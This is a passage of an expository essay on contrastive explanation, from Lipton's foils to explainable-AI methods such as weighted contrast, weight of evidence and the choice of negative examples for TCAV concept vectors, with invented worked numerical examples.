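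Lipton suggests that when we compare Smith with Jones, we often want to know what would have been different about Smith if he had stayed healthy. We can't observe a healthy Smith, so we use Jones as a substitute.

If Gijsbers is right, the paresis example is a poor guide to what happens when we change the foil within a single case. But we can make the same point with the plays. Lipton couldn't have been at *Jumpers* and *Candide* at the same time, and his taste in plays still explains one contrast and not the other.

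### When the foil is simply "not P"

A plain "Why P?" may be short for "Why P rather than not-P?" In 2011, Gijsbers recommended reading it that way whenever no narrower contrast is apparent, so that one theory could cover all explanations.

He also gave a rule for comparing how hard such questions are. If P stays the same and Q is a special case of Q′, the question with Q as its foil is never harder than the one with Q′. For the classifier, being labelled "truck" is a special case of not being labelled "car", so a complete explanation of why the label was "car" rather than anything else would also explain why it wasn't "truck". The reverse doesn't hold, because the lack of a cargo bed may explain why the label wasn't "truck" but not why it wasn't "dog", since dogs don't have cargo beds either.

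Lipton thought that a specific foil could sometimes make a question harder. For example, Kate's good essay seems to explain why she won a prize, but it doesn't explain why she won rather than Frank, whose essay may have been just as good. Gijsbers replies that if Frank's essay was just as good, Kate's essay didn't explain why she won, either. Its quality was relevant to her winning but wasn't a complete explanation.

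His distinction resolves an apparent contradiction about wheels. The more alternatives there are, the more facts become relevant, because each fact may rule something out. Wheels are irrelevant to "car rather than truck" but relevant to "car rather than not a car", since they count against "dog". But the second question is harder to answer completely, because wheels don't rule out "truck" or "bicycle".

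Lipton gives another reason why "not P" makes a difficult foil. To say what made the difference between P and not-P, we need to know what would have been different beforehand if P hadn't happened, and we often can't tell. Johnson might have lost his race because he was injured, or because any one of his rivals had trained harder. Specifying that he lost to Christie narrows the possibilities. Lipton borrows Garfinkel's term "limited negation" for foils like "Johnson lost to Christie", which implies that Johnson didn't win but excludes most of the ways he could have failed to win.

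Suppose a car is belching black smoke and its owner obtains a full list of conditions that together guarantee the smoke. Lipton points out that many of these conditions are also necessary for the engine to run. Removing one of those would stop the smoke but also the car. The complement of "smoking" includes a dead engine, but the owner wants to know why the car is smoking rather than running normally.

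A well-chosen comparison also shows which conditions to hold fixed. Suppose India had a famine one year that might have been prevented if there had been no drought, or if the government had stored enough food. If we compare that year with other years, when India had no reserves either, we hold the lack of reserves fixed, and the drought explains the famine. If we compare India with other countries that had the same drought, the explanation is the lack of reserves. Lipton adds that we don't need to know all the similarities, because the comparison holds them fixed whether or not we have noticed them.

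By the same reasoning, a photograph of a truck on the same street would be a more useful comparison for the car photograph than a random one. The road, daylight and wheels would be the same in both, so we could disregard them. A random photograph might differ in all of these, and we wouldn't know which differences mattered.

### Explanations without a contrast

Paul Humphreys argued in 1989 that not every explanation needs a foil, because someone might want to know why a sample of copper burned green without wondering why it wasn't red or any other particular colour. Van Fraassen uses a similar question as an example in which the contrast, green rather than some other colour, is too obvious to need stating.

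But a questioner could reject every contrast on offer and simply want to know why there is a green flame. The only foil left is the absence of a green flame. David-Hillel Ruben called adding this sort of "rather than not" a "tedious pleonasm", and it does add no information. "Rather than *Candide*" lets us assume that Lipton went to one of two plays, but "rather than not" only lets us assume that he either went to *Jumpers* or didn't, which we already knew.

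In 2011 Gijsbers firmly held that explanation is contrastive, but he later concluded that the two views are compatible. On this later view, a full explanation of P would include everything that made a difference to whether P happened, and an explanation of "P rather than Q" includes only the part that made the difference between P and Q. So explanations without a contrast exist in principle, but nobody ever gives one in full.

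Gijsbers shows how much a full explanation would require with a story about a man who sees a colleague fall past his third-floor window. The colleague was falling past the fifth floor a second earlier, and it follows from the laws of motion that he would then pass the third. This hardly helps the man at the window, who wants to know why his colleague is falling rather than safely indoors. Even that contrastive question has no complete answer, since one could go on indefinitely about the colleague's state of mind and what had led to it. Gijsbers therefore thinks the remaining disagreement is about how to use the word "explanation".

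This settles most of the dispute, though van Fraassen would object that partial explanations don't add up to a full one. After a fatal road accident, a town planner blames the tall shrubs at the bend and a mechanic blames the brakes. The planner takes the brakes as given and the mechanic takes the shrubs as given, and van Fraassen argues that we can't do both at once. He denies that an omniscient being would automatically have a complete explanation, because information only becomes an explanation when it answers somebody's question. We could still make a useful list of both answers and what each takes for granted, but it would be a list of separate explanations.

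### Miller's definition for artificial intelligence

The computer scientist Tim Miller brought this literature into explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI systems' decisions understandable to people. In a 2019 survey, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, he argued that people who ask why P happened usually want to know why it happened instead of some Q, which they often don't state. A program that explains its decisions therefore has to work out what Q is.

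Miller's *Contrastive Explanation* (2021) turned Lipton's difference condition into a formal definition. It extends an earlier definition of explanation by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, and it uses structural causal models, which are sets of variables with equations showing how each variable's value depends on others. In outline, a contrastive cause of "P rather than Q" is a pair ⟨X = x, X = y⟩, where x and y assign values to the same set of variables X. The values x are the actual ones and are part of a cause of P. Q did not happen, but the values y would be part of a cause of Q in some hypothetical version of the situation. Every variable in X must have a different value in x than in y.

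Miller illustrated the idea with a program that identifies arthropods from pictures. If asked why it labeled a picture "spider" rather than "beetle", part of the answer is that the animal in the picture has eight legs, whereas a beetle has six. The lack of a stinger can't be part of the answer, because beetles have no stinger either. A second definition in the same paper covers cases like Smith and Jones, in which P happened in one situation and Q in another.

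The outline allows Q to be "not a spider". If the program can also return "bee", the missing stinger may then count as an explanation, because a picture with a stinger could have been labelled "bee". But someone who was only unsure whether the picture showed a spider or a beetle would learn nothing from that explanation.

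## How a classifier's other classes make up the complement

If a classifier can return only "spider", "beetle" or "bee", then "not a spider" means "beetle" or "bee". But someone still has to decide how much weight to give each of them. If the animal in the picture looks a lot like a beetle and nothing like a bee, an explanation that weights the two equally gives half its weight to an unlikely alternative.

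The same goes for the example classifier, where "not a car" means truck, bicycle or dog. Its softmax function already implies one definition of "not a car", which we can find by calculating the odds of "car" against the other classes combined.

### The odds of "car" against the rest

The photograph from the first section has logits of 3 for car, 2 for truck, 0 for bicycle and −1 for dog. Write exp(y) for e to the power of y. Softmax divides the exp of each logit by the same total, so the total cancels when we divide the probability of "car" by the combined probability of the other classes:

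odds of "car" = exp(3) / (exp(2) + exp(0) + exp(−1)) = 20.09 / 8.76 = 2.29

The natural logarithm of the odds is the log-odds. If we use each class's name for its logit, it is:

log-odds = car − log(exp(truck) + exp(bicycle) + exp(dog)) = 3 − 2.17 = 0.83

The second term, 2.17, is a kind of joint score for "not a car". It is slightly higher than the truck logit of 2, because truck contributes most of the sum and the other two classes add a little.

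To find out which parts of the photograph matter, many explanation methods use gradients. The gradient of a score lists how fast the score changes as each pixel value increases slightly. When we take the gradient of the log-odds, the joint score turns into a weighted average:

gradient of log-odds = gradient of car − (0.84 × gradient of truck + 0.11 × gradient of bicycle + 0.04 × gradient of dog)

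Each weight is the exponential of that class's logit divided by the sum of the three exponentials, so the weights add up to one, apart from rounding. They are the classifier's probabilities for the three classes, given that "car" is wrong and one of the three is right. The weight for "truck" is 0.84, so for this photograph "not a car" mostly means "truck".

Now take a second photograph, with logits of 3 for car, −1 for truck, 2 for bicycle and 0 for dog. These are the same four numbers in a different order, so the probability of "car" is again 0.70, but the weights are different:

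| | Probability of "car" | Truck | Bicycle | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First photograph | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Second photograph | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.84 | 0.11 |

For the second photograph, "not a car" mostly means "bicycle". Someone who saw only the label and the confidence could not tell that the alternative had changed.

We get the same result if we explain the probability of "car" instead of its log-odds. The gradient of a probability p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the log-odds. Here that factor is 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21 for every pixel, so the explanation becomes fainter but keeps its pattern.

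### Explaining the score for "car" alone

Many methods explain only the car logit and ignore the other classes. According to Wang and Wang's *Why Not Other Classes?* (2022), some do so more or less by accident. Classifiers built with PyTorch, a popular software library, usually output logits without the softmax step, so people often apply a method designed to explain a probability to a logit.

Wang and Wang use a simple linear model to show why this is a problem, and their argument also applies to the example classifier. Suppose the network adds 5 to all four logits whenever a photograph shows daylight. The probabilities don't change, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. But an explanation of the car logit would count daylight as 5 points in favour of "car", and an explanation of the dog logit would count it as 5 points in favour of "dog".

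Subtracting a weighted average of the other classes' scores removes the 5 points, whatever the weights, as long as they add up to one. Mean contrast, as Wang and Wang call it, gives every other class the same weight. Max contrast puts all the weight on the other class with the highest score. Wang and Wang propose weighted contrast, which uses the softmax weights derived above.

The choice can matter a lot. Suppose that making the enclosed cabin slightly more prominent raises the car and truck logits and lowers the bicycle and dog logits, all at a rate of 1. This is how much the cabin would count in favour of "car":

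| Method | First photograph | Second photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Car logit alone | 1 | 1 |
| Mean contrast | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Max contrast | 0 | 2 |
| Weighted contrast | 0.31 | 1.92 |

The first two methods give the cabin the same importance in both photographs. The last two give it little or no importance when the main competing class is "truck", since trucks also have cabins, and a lot of importance when that class is "bicycle".

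Mean contrast also depends on how finely the list of classes divides the non-cars. If the list had a hundred dog breeds instead of a single dog class, dogs would make up 98% of "not a car", even for a photograph with no dog in it. Softmax weights reduce this problem but don't remove it. A hundred breeds with a logit of −1 each would together still outweigh a truck class with a logit of 2.

### Units for "non-elephant" and "non-zebra"

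In *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016), which predates Wang and Wang's work, Zhang, Lin and colleagues tried to build the complement into the network as a unit of its own. They started with a method that traces a class's score back through the network to produce a heat map of the image. At each layer, the method divides the score among the neurons below in proportion to their activation and their connection weight, ignoring negative weights. In a picture of elephants and zebras, however, the heat map for "elephant" also covered the zebras.

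To correct this, they copied the output unit for "elephant" and reversed the sign of every weight coming into the copy. They called the copy a non-elephant classifier. Subtracting the copy's heat map from the original unit's heat map cancels what the two have in common and leaves the elephant highlighted.

The contrast helped when the task was to point at an object. Zhang and colleagues checked whether the brightest spot on the map fell on the right object. They used crowded photographs from a collection called COCO, in which the object was small and had at least one other kind of object near it. Accuracy with GoogleNet, a widely used image classifier, rose from 37.1% to 48.3%. When the task was to draw a box around the main object in a picture, the contrast raised the error rate from 38.7% to 57.0%. The contrastive map tends to highlight only the most distinctive part of an object, which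 is enough for pointing but not for finding its edges.

The flipped unit doesn't involve the other classes. Whether this is a fault depends on the classifier. Some classifiers give a separate yes-or-no answer for each class, so one picture can be labelled both "elephant" and "zebra". They turn each logit y into a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−y)), and changing the sign of y gives exactly the probability of "no". For these classifiers, the flipped unit is the complement, as long as its constant term changes sign too. Zhang and colleagues trained the classifiers in their pointing test this way.

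In a softmax classifier, the flipped unit is harder to justify. Adding the same amount to a neuron's weight for every class doesn't affect the probabilities, but it can turn a negative weight into a positive one, which would move the neuron from the "non-elephant" unit to the "elephant" unit.

The effect of flipping the weights also depends on how the explanation method uses them. When Zhang and colleagues tried it with ordinary gradients, they got a blank map. Their gradient maps showed only the size of each gradient, and changing the sign of the weights doesn't change that size, so the maps from the original and flipped weights were identical and subtracting one from the other left nothing.

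In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) compared the flipped unit with a complement made from the other classes. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, another method that distributes a class's score back to the pixels. Without a contrast, its heat maps for a network's three most likely classes were almost identical, and a map for ten classes drawn at random from the top hundred looked almost the same too. They then built "non-zebra" in two ways, by spreading the zebra score evenly over all the other classes and by flipping the weights.

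Both versions separated zebras from elephants in photographs that showed both. They also located objects about equally well in VGG16, another common image classifier, and Gu and colleagues took this as a sign that the two are equivalent. That conclusion seems too strong, because the test checks whether the highlighted area lies inside a box around the object. Any subtraction that removes the background and the other objects will do well, however "non-zebra" is defined.

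The gains were modest on another test, in which the researchers covered the most important spot in each picture with a patch of average colour and measured how far the correct class's score fell. In VGG16 it fell by 0.371 with the original method, 0.384 with the even spread and 0.391 with flipped weights. It fell further, by 0.448, with guided backpropagation, which uses no contrast. Gu and colleagues also acknowledge that their explanations for similar classes are still similar, so a contrast that separates a zebra from an elephant may not separate a car from a truck.

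### What weighted contrast achieved

Wang and Wang tested their method on this kind of fine distinction, using collections of photographs of birds, aircraft, food, flowers and cars. The classifier gave one bird photograph a probability of 0.731 for northern fulmar and 0.221 for black-footed albatross. They made heat maps for "albatross" and blurred the pixels that counted against it, which should make "albatross" more likely. With Grad-CAM, a common method that explains the logit, its probability fell from 0.221 to 0.013, while with the weighted version of Grad-CAM it rose to 0.835.

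They repeated this kind of test on all photographs in which the second most likely class had a probability above 0.1. For the birds, the second class averaged 29% of the top two classes' combined probability. When the researchers kept only the pixels in favour of the second class and blurred the rest, its share rose to 41% with ordinary Grad-CAM and to 78% with the weighted version. Keeping only the pixels against it should have lowered its share, but only the weighted version did so, to 14%, while the share rose to 42% with the ordinary one.

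Weighted contrast can also pick up a third class, which max contrast misses. In one photograph, the bird's head counted towards both the most likely class, groove-billed ani, and the third most likely, shiny cowbird. Weighted contrast showed that the head counted more towards the cowbird. With 200 kinds of bird, mean contrast was almost the same as no contrast, because each of the 199 alternatives had a tiny weight and their effects largely cancelled out.

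Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the main experiments with their own code and got similar numbers. In their version of the bird test, the second class's share rose from 29% to 46% with ordinary Grad-CAM and to 76% with the weighted version. Their heat maps showed much larger areas counting against each class than the originals did. They suspect the difference comes from how Wang and Wang drew their maps, which the original paper doesn't describe.

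Eriksson and colleagues also fairly criticize the tests. Weighted contrast is equivalent to explaining the probability, and the tests measure changes in the probability, so we would expect it to beat a method that explains the logit. The scores therefore show that the two methods explain different quantities, but not that weighted contrast is better for every purpose. Wang and Wang themselves found that explanations of the logit are better at locating the object.

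The contrast also tends to fade when one class dominates. Eriksson and colleagues looked at bird photographs in which the second class had a probability below 0.1 and the first averaged 0.985. When they kept only the pixels that favoured the first class, its probability was almost the same with the ordinary method (0.981) as with the weighted one (0.979).

High confidence alone doesn't cause this. If we raised the car logit in the first photograph from 3 to 13, the classifier would be almost certain of "car", but truck would still have 84% of the weight in "not a car". The bird case differs, as Eriksson and colleagues explain, because when a classifier is very sure of a bird, the second most likely class is usually about as unlikely as the third. "Not this bird" is then a mixture of many species whose heat maps partly cancel one another. Gradients also tend to be larger for classes with higher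 logits, so the top class's map outweighs what is left.

They also tried the method on vision transformers, networks that process an image as a grid of patches. Most of the Grad-CAM maps made no sense, but a technique that tracks how information from the patches mixes from layer to layer worked better. For a photograph of food with two likely labels, it highlighted the noodles for "pad thai" and the rice for the other label, and the weighted version brought out more detail. When one dish had a much higher probability than many others at about 5% each, the weighted map was again similar to the ordinary one.

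### Weight of evidence

The softmax weights describe the alternatives after the classifier has processed the whole photograph. We might instead want to know what a single piece of evidence, such as visible wheels, contributes. One measure of this is the weight of evidence, the logarithm of how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, trace the idea to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce in 1878 and use it to explain classifiers. For a hypothesis h and evidence e, the usual definition compares h with its complement:

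weight of evidence = log(probability of e if h is true / probability of e if h is false)

A positive weight counts in favour of h and a negative one against it. If people with flu are twice as likely to have a fever as people without flu, a fever has a weight of log 2, or about 0.69, in favour of flu. By Bayes' rule, adding this to the log-odds of flu before we knew about the fever gives the log-odds afterwards.

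For "car", we need the probability of seeing wheels in a picture of something that is not a car. There is no single such probability, because trucks, bicycles and dogs have different ones. We have to average them according to how common each class is among the non-cars. Suppose that wheels are visible in 85% of car pictures, 95% of truck pictures, 90% of bicycle pictures and 1% of dog pictures. (These figures are invented, as are the others in this example.) Here are the results for two collections of photographs:

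| Non-cars in the collection | Wheels visible among non-cars | Weight of evidence for "car" |
|---|---|---|
| 80% dogs, 10% trucks, 10% bicycles | 0.193 | +1.48 |
| 5% dogs, 60% trucks, 35% bicycles | 0.886 | −0.04 |

Wheels are good evidence for "car" in the first collection and very slight evidence against it in the second, even though cars, trucks, bicycles and dogs look the same in both. If trucks and bicycles are equally common, wheels become evidence for "car" once dogs make up more than about 8% of the non-cars.

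The weights against individual classes don't depend on the collection. Wheels have a weight of +4.44 for car against dog, −0.11 against truck and −0.06 against bicycle. The frequencies of dogs, trucks and bicycles matter only when we combine the three classes into "not a car".

The mixture also changes as evidence comes in. In the first collection, dogs are 80% of all the non-cars but only 4% of those with visible wheels. The rest of the wheeled non-cars are trucks and bicycles in almost equal numbers. So once we have taken the wheels into account, the next piece of evidence has to distinguish a car mainly from trucks and bicycles.

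The weight each piece of evidence gets therefore depends on the order in which we count it. Suppose a windscreen is visible in 90% of car and truck pictures, 2% of bicycle pictures and 1% of dog pictures, and that wheels and windscreens appear independently within each class. If we count the wheels first, they get +1.48 and the windscreen adds +0.69. If we count the windscreen first, it gets +2.20 and the wheels get −0.03. The total is 2.17 either way, but in the second case the wheels seem irrelevant to the label, because the windscreen has already ruled out most of the dogs.

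Alvarez-Melis and colleagues mention that the order of the features can affect the values. They suggest basing the order on known dependencies between the features, or else choosing it at random or by the size of the weights.

### Ruling out the other classes in stages

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues think that comparing a class with its full complement is unlikely to be useful when there are many classes. Their example is a doctor who has to explain the evidence for one disease against a hundred thousand others. Alvarez-Melis, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019) had already made the same objection about 999 others in *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations*. Neither paper tests this directly, but the wheels example shows what can go wrong even with three alternatives. Its figure of +1.48 combines a very strong reason to rule out dogs with no reason to rule out trucks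 or bicycles, and a reader can't tell this from the number.

Their solution is to rule out the other classes a group at a time. The algorithm starts with the full list and repeats the following steps:

1. Choose a smaller group of classes that includes the predicted one. The remaining classes are the ones to rule out at this stage.
2. Show how likely the chosen group was, relative to the remaining classes, before any evidence.
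3. Compute the weight of evidence of each feature, or group of related features, for the chosen group against the remaining classes, and add up the results.
4. Continue with the chosen group until it contains only the predicted class.

A medical program might first explain why the illness is viral rather than bacterial and then why it is flu rather than another viral disease. If there are no natural groups, the algorithm picks the split with the highest score, which is the total weight of evidence minus a penalty for uneven splits. A list of 1,000 classes would take about ten stages if each stage halved the list.

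Suppose that half of all the photographs show cars and that the non-cars are those of the first collection above. If wheels were the only evidence, the algorithm would go through these stages:

| Classes kept | Class ruled out | Weight of evidence from wheels |
|---|---|---|
| car, truck, bicycle | dog | +4.46 |
| car, truck | bicycle | −0.05 |
| car | truck | −0.11 |

This is much more informative than a single +1.48. It shows that the wheels rule out a dog and that the classifier must have chosen "car" over "bicycle" and "truck" for other reasons.

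But the method only partly solves the problem with complements. Whenever a stage involves a group of classes, its weight of evidence is still based on an average that depends on how common those classes are. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues present the weight of evidence as a way to keep class frequencies separate from the evidence, because people are bad at combining the two. The separation is complete only when the comparison is between two single classes.

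The classes can also be grouped in ways that few people would think of. The 2019 paper explains how a neural network classified a handwritten digit, and one stage of the explanation compares "9 or 4" with "3 or 7". The strongest evidence came from parts of the image that would be unusual in a 3 or a 7, which makes sense once we look at the image.

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues evaluated the method by interviewing ten machine-learning practitioners while they used it. After a tutorial of about 40 minutes, the participants answered questions about a model that sorts news articles into six categories, such as "Business" and "Lifestyle". They could choose between an explanation in stages and one that covered all the alternatives at once. Some of the questions asked why the model hadn't predicted a particular subset of categories.

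Seven of the ten answered these questions accurately using the stages. One compared the stages to a "story of how the prediction was made". Some of the more experienced participants were wary of the groups because the program had chosen them automatically. Two participants gave wrong answers because they confused a negative weight of evidence with a negative feature value.

The study shows that people can use explanations in stages, but it doesn't quite show that the full complement is unhelpful. The researchers designed those questions so that they could be answered precisely only by using the stages, and ten people are too few for statistics. Perhaps more worrying, seven participants had trouble with the probabilities of the classes before any evidence, and most ignored them or used them wrongly. People need to understand those probabilities to know what a group such as "not a car" stands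 for.

The method is also hard to apply to photographs because it needs the probability of each feature given the class, while most classifiers compute only the probability of the class given the features. Estimating the missing probabilities requires training a second model, which is difficult for images. Using concepts instead of pixels is a way to avoid this problem. *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (Conti, Daka and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Le and others that extracts concepts from images and computes the weight of evidence for each.

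### Pictures that belong to none of the classes

So far, "not a car" has meant one of the other labels on the list, but for a photograph of a teapot, all of those are wrong too. Softmax can't express this because it uses only the differences between logits. If a picture had logits of −7, −8, −10 and −11, the probability of "car" would be 0.70, as for the first photograph, and truck would again have 84% of the weight in "not a car". We can't just treat low logits as a warning either. Training a softmax classifier affects only the differences between logits, so their general level may not mean anything.

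A common remedy is to add a background or "none of these" class, such as the dustbin class from the first section. It gets its own logit and adds one more term to the sum for "not a car".

Suppose the teapot has logits of 1 for car and 0 for truck, bicycle and dog. Without a background class, the probability of "car" is 0.48. If we add a background class with a logit of 4, that probability falls to 0.05, and background makes up 95% of "not a car". For the first photograph, a background logit of −1 would change little, since background would have only 4% of the weight. Adding the background class is an improvement because the complement now includes "something else entirely" when that fits the picture and otherwise stays much the same.

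The background (or "dustbin") class is defined only by the pictures the researchers trained it on. Those pictures included no tractors, so nothing determined what logit a tractor should get. An explanation of why a picture is a car rather than background would also depend on the training pictures. If most of them showed indoor scenes, the road under the car might count as a strong reason for "car", even though trucks and bicycles are on roads too.

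When a classifier has a separate unfamiliarity score, as in *Open Horizons*, it labels a picture "car" because the picture was familiar enough and car had the highest logit. The gradient of the log-odds covers only the second reason. To explain why the label wasn't "unknown", we would also have to explain the unfamiliarity score, which doesn't compare the picture with any particular alternative.

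The experimenter's choice of known classes also affects the complement. Suppose trucks are among the unknown classes, so the example classifier has only car, bicycle and dog, and the first photograph's logits for these three stay the same. (A retrained network would probably give somewhat different logits.) The probability of "car" rises from 0.70 to 0.94, and "not a car" is now 73% bicycle and 27% dog. The photograph looks as much like a truck as before, but "not a car" no longer includes "truck".

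## How the choice of negative examples changes a concept vector

Removing "truck" from a classifier's classes excludes the most likely alternative to a car from "not a car". A researcher training a concept vector can have the same effect by leaving trucks out of the negative examples. This changes only the direction the researcher labels "car", not the classifier.

### From two sets of pictures to a score

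Concept vectors let people ask about properties that a classifier has no label for, such as whether stripes matter when a network recognises zebras. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* does this with a method called TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors":

1. Collect positive examples, such as photographs of striped things, and a negative set, such as random photographs.
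2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept vector is the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the positive examples.
4. For each picture of a zebra, compute how fast the zebra logit changes as the activations move along the concept vector. This rate is the picture's sensitivity to the concept.
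5. Compute the TCAV score, which is the fraction of the zebra pictures that have a positive sensitivity.

If 80 out of 100 zebra pictures have a positive sensitivity, the score is 0.8. A score near 1 means moving towards "striped" usually raises the zebra logit, near 0 means it usually doesn't, and near 0.5 means it has no consistent effect.

Any two sets of pictures produce a vector, even if both are random. To guard against meaningless vectors, the method repeats the training with new batches of random photographs, typically 500 times, and tests whether the average score differs from 0.5. This can reveal whether a result depends on one particular batch, but not whether it depends on the kind of picture in the negative set, because every batch contains the same kind.

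### Cars against random images and cars against trucks

Suppose a layer has only two activations. The first responds to wheels and painted metal, and the second to a low, rounded roof. The average activations are (4, 3) for cars, (4, 0) for trucks and (0, 0) for random images.

The simplest way to get a concept vector is the difference of means, which subtracts the average activations of the negative examples from those of the positive examples. In a two-dimensional example, the vector for "car" is (4, 3) when the negatives are random images. When the negatives are trucks, it is (0, 3), because cars and trucks have the same average first activation. The cosine of the angle between the two vectors is (4 × 0 + 3 × 3) / (5 × 3) = 0.6, so they are about 53 degrees apart.

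To use a vector as a detector, we can scale it to length 1, take its dot product with a picture's activations, and call the picture a car if the result is more than halfway from the negative average to the car average. The last row of the table adds a picture at (0, 3) of a tortoise, which has a low, rounded outline but no wheels.

| | Random images as negatives | Trucks as negatives |
|---|---|---|
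| Cutoff | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Average car | 5.0 (car) | 3.0 (car) |
| Average truck | 3.2 (car) | 0 (not a car) |
| Average random image | 0 (not a car) | 0 (not a car) |
| Tortoise | 1.8 (not a car) | 3.0 (car) |

The car detector trained with random images as negative examples mistakes a truck for a car, while the one trained with trucks as negative examples mistakes a tortoise for a car. Both detectors separate cars from random images perfectly, so testing them on random images wouldn't reveal this difference.

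The choice of negatives can also reverse a TCAV score. Suppose that, for every picture of a truck, the truck logit rises by 2 for each unit of the first activation and falls by 1 for each unit of the second. With random negatives, the sensitivity of "truck" to the concept "car" is 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 = 1, so the TCAV score is 1. With trucks as negatives, the sensitivity is −1 and the score is 0. An analyst who used random negatives would report that car features always raise the truck logit, while one who used trucks would report that they never do, although both studied the same network and used the same photographs of cars.

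Mixing the two kinds of negatives helps in this example. If half the negatives are trucks and half are random images, the vector is (2, 3), and the detector rejects both the truck and the tortoise. It rejects both whenever trucks make up between 25% and about 66% of the negatives. Random photographs would rarely include that many trucks, so an analyst would have to add them deliberately.

Accidentally including some cars in the negative set does less harm than leaving out the trucks, at least with the difference of means and if the stray cars are typical ones. A random sample of CIFAR-10 is about one-tenth automobiles. If a tenth of the negatives in this example were cars and the rest were random images without cars, the negative average would be (0.4, 0.3) and the vector would be (3.6, 2.7), which is shorter than (4, 3) but points in the same direction.

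### Regular and irregular blood vessels

In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) had to choose negative examples for a medical classifier. They took a network trained on everyday photographs and trained it further to recognise melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in pictures of skin lesions. They looked for concepts that dermatologists use, such as whether the blood vessels in a lesion are regular or irregular. An earlier study by Yan and others had used concept vectors for skin cancer without making clear what the negative examples were.

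Nicolson and colleagues trained 30 vectors for each concept, using 70 pictures per concept. Experts had labelled each medical feature in the pictures as regular (or typical), irregular (or atypical), or absent. With random pictures as negatives, the detectors for the medical concepts were right only 50 to 65% of the time, and guessing between two equally large sets would give 50%. Using pictures labelled "absent" as negatives raised the accuracy to between 60 and 75%. Detectors for things that should not affect the diagnosis, such as a ruler or dark corners in the picture, reached 80 to 90%.

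The better detectors, however, gave several pairs of opposite concepts unexpectedly similar vectors. The vector for regular vessels had a cosine of 0.11 with the vector for irregular vessels, but zero or less with every other concept's vector. Nicolson and colleagues had expected the vectors for these two opposites to point in opposing directions, or at least to be less alike than those for unrelated concepts. The similarity disappeared with random negatives, and the researchers suspect that it arose because the opposites shared a negative set.

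A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that the first of two activations responds to visible vessels and the second to how regular they are. The average is (3, 1) for regular vessels, (3, −1) for irregular vessels and (0, 0) for lesions without vessels. The difference of means then gives these vectors:

| Negative set | Vector for "regular" | Vector for "irregular" | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
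| Lesions without vessels | (3, 1) | (3, −1) | 0.8 |
| Equal numbers of all three kinds | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 0 |
| The opposite concept | (0, 2) | (0, −2) | −1 |

If both concepts have lesions without vessels as their negatives, both vectors mostly mean "has vessels". The label "absent" sounds like the natural negative, but the complement of "regular vessels" among skin lesions also includes lesions with irregular vessels. Leaving those out removes the very pictures that would have taught the detector what "regular" means. (The real cosine of 0.11 is far smaller than 0.8, so sharing a negative set explains at most a slight resemblance between the actual vectors.)

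Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of medical vectors could produce meaningful TCAV scores, because the random negatives gave inaccurate detectors and the "absent" negatives gave vectors that didn't seem to represent their concepts. The scores themselves showed little sign of these problems. Those for many of the medical concepts were consistent from layer to layer, and the irregular features had high scores for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect. The scores were also broadly similar with both negative sets. I still think the conclusion is right, because a score that agrees with medical knowledge is weak evidence if its vector may represent something other than the intended concept.

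In another experiment, the researchers made their own pictures of coloured shapes, so they knew the correct answer. In one version, only triangles could be red. A network trained on these pictures identified striped triangles in all 2,374 test pictures that contained them. Many of those triangles weren't red, so the network probably didn't rely on redness. But "red" still got a high TCAV score for striped triangles. The positive examples of "red" all contained a triangle, while the random negatives often didn't, so the vector for "red" also pointed towards "triangle". Using triangles of other colours as the negatives would probably have separated the two concepts.

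### Why more random pictures are not enough

Even if everyone used random photographs, they would draw different ones and get different vectors. Wenkmann and Garreau note in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that an analyst might get a TCAV score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another, and so find an effect in only one of them.

Under fairly mild assumptions, the variance of a concept vector, summed over its coordinates, provably falls in proportion to 1/N as the number N of random examples grows. In experiments that trained 50 vectors at each of several sample sizes from 10 to 300, the variance fell at roughly this rate in image classifiers, a network that predicts income from personal data, models that process text, and models that combine images and text.

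However, a larger sample only makes the estimate more precise for the kind of negatives already chosen. According to *Concept activation vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025), the expected value of a difference-of-means vector is the average for the concept minus the average for the population the negatives come from. In the car example, a larger sample of random images brings the vector closer to (4, 3), while a larger sample of trucks brings it closer to (0, 3).

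Schnoor and colleagues call the choice of negative examples "rather arbitrary" and say that earlier work largely overlooked how much it matters. In one of their experiments, the negatives for the concept "blue" were pure noise, like a screen of static. They also devised an attack that manipulates a concept vector so that the sensitivities of chosen classes become mostly positive or mostly negative, and demonstrated it on a CIFAR-10 classifier. The attack works directly on the activations, so it shows how bad the problem could get but not how often an ordinary choice of photographs causes it.

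Their formula for the variance also has a term for the positive examples, which doesn't shrink when an analyst adds negatives. This matters because positive examples are usually scarce. Concepts in Broden, a widely used collection of labelled images, average about 50 examples each. Wenkmann and Garreau's result leaves out the term for positive examples because they treat those examples as fixed.

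The TCAV score may stay unstable even when the vector is stable. The score counts only whether each picture's sensitivity is positive, and a tiny change in the vector can flip the sign of a sensitivity near zero. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance of the score often stopped falling at medium or large sample sizes. They recommend dividing the random examples among several runs and averaging the scores. *α-TCAV* instead recommends training one vector on all the examples, since smaller samples make each vector noisier. It also recommends replacing the yes-or-no count with a gradual one, in which a sensitivity near zero counts as about half. Under certain assumptions about how the activations vary, this method matches the average of the separate runs and has no more variance.

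Neither method would have helped the two analysts who disagreed about trucks. Their sensitivities were 1 and −1, far from zero, so with enough data each would get a stable score and still think the other was wrong.

### The same concept in two collections

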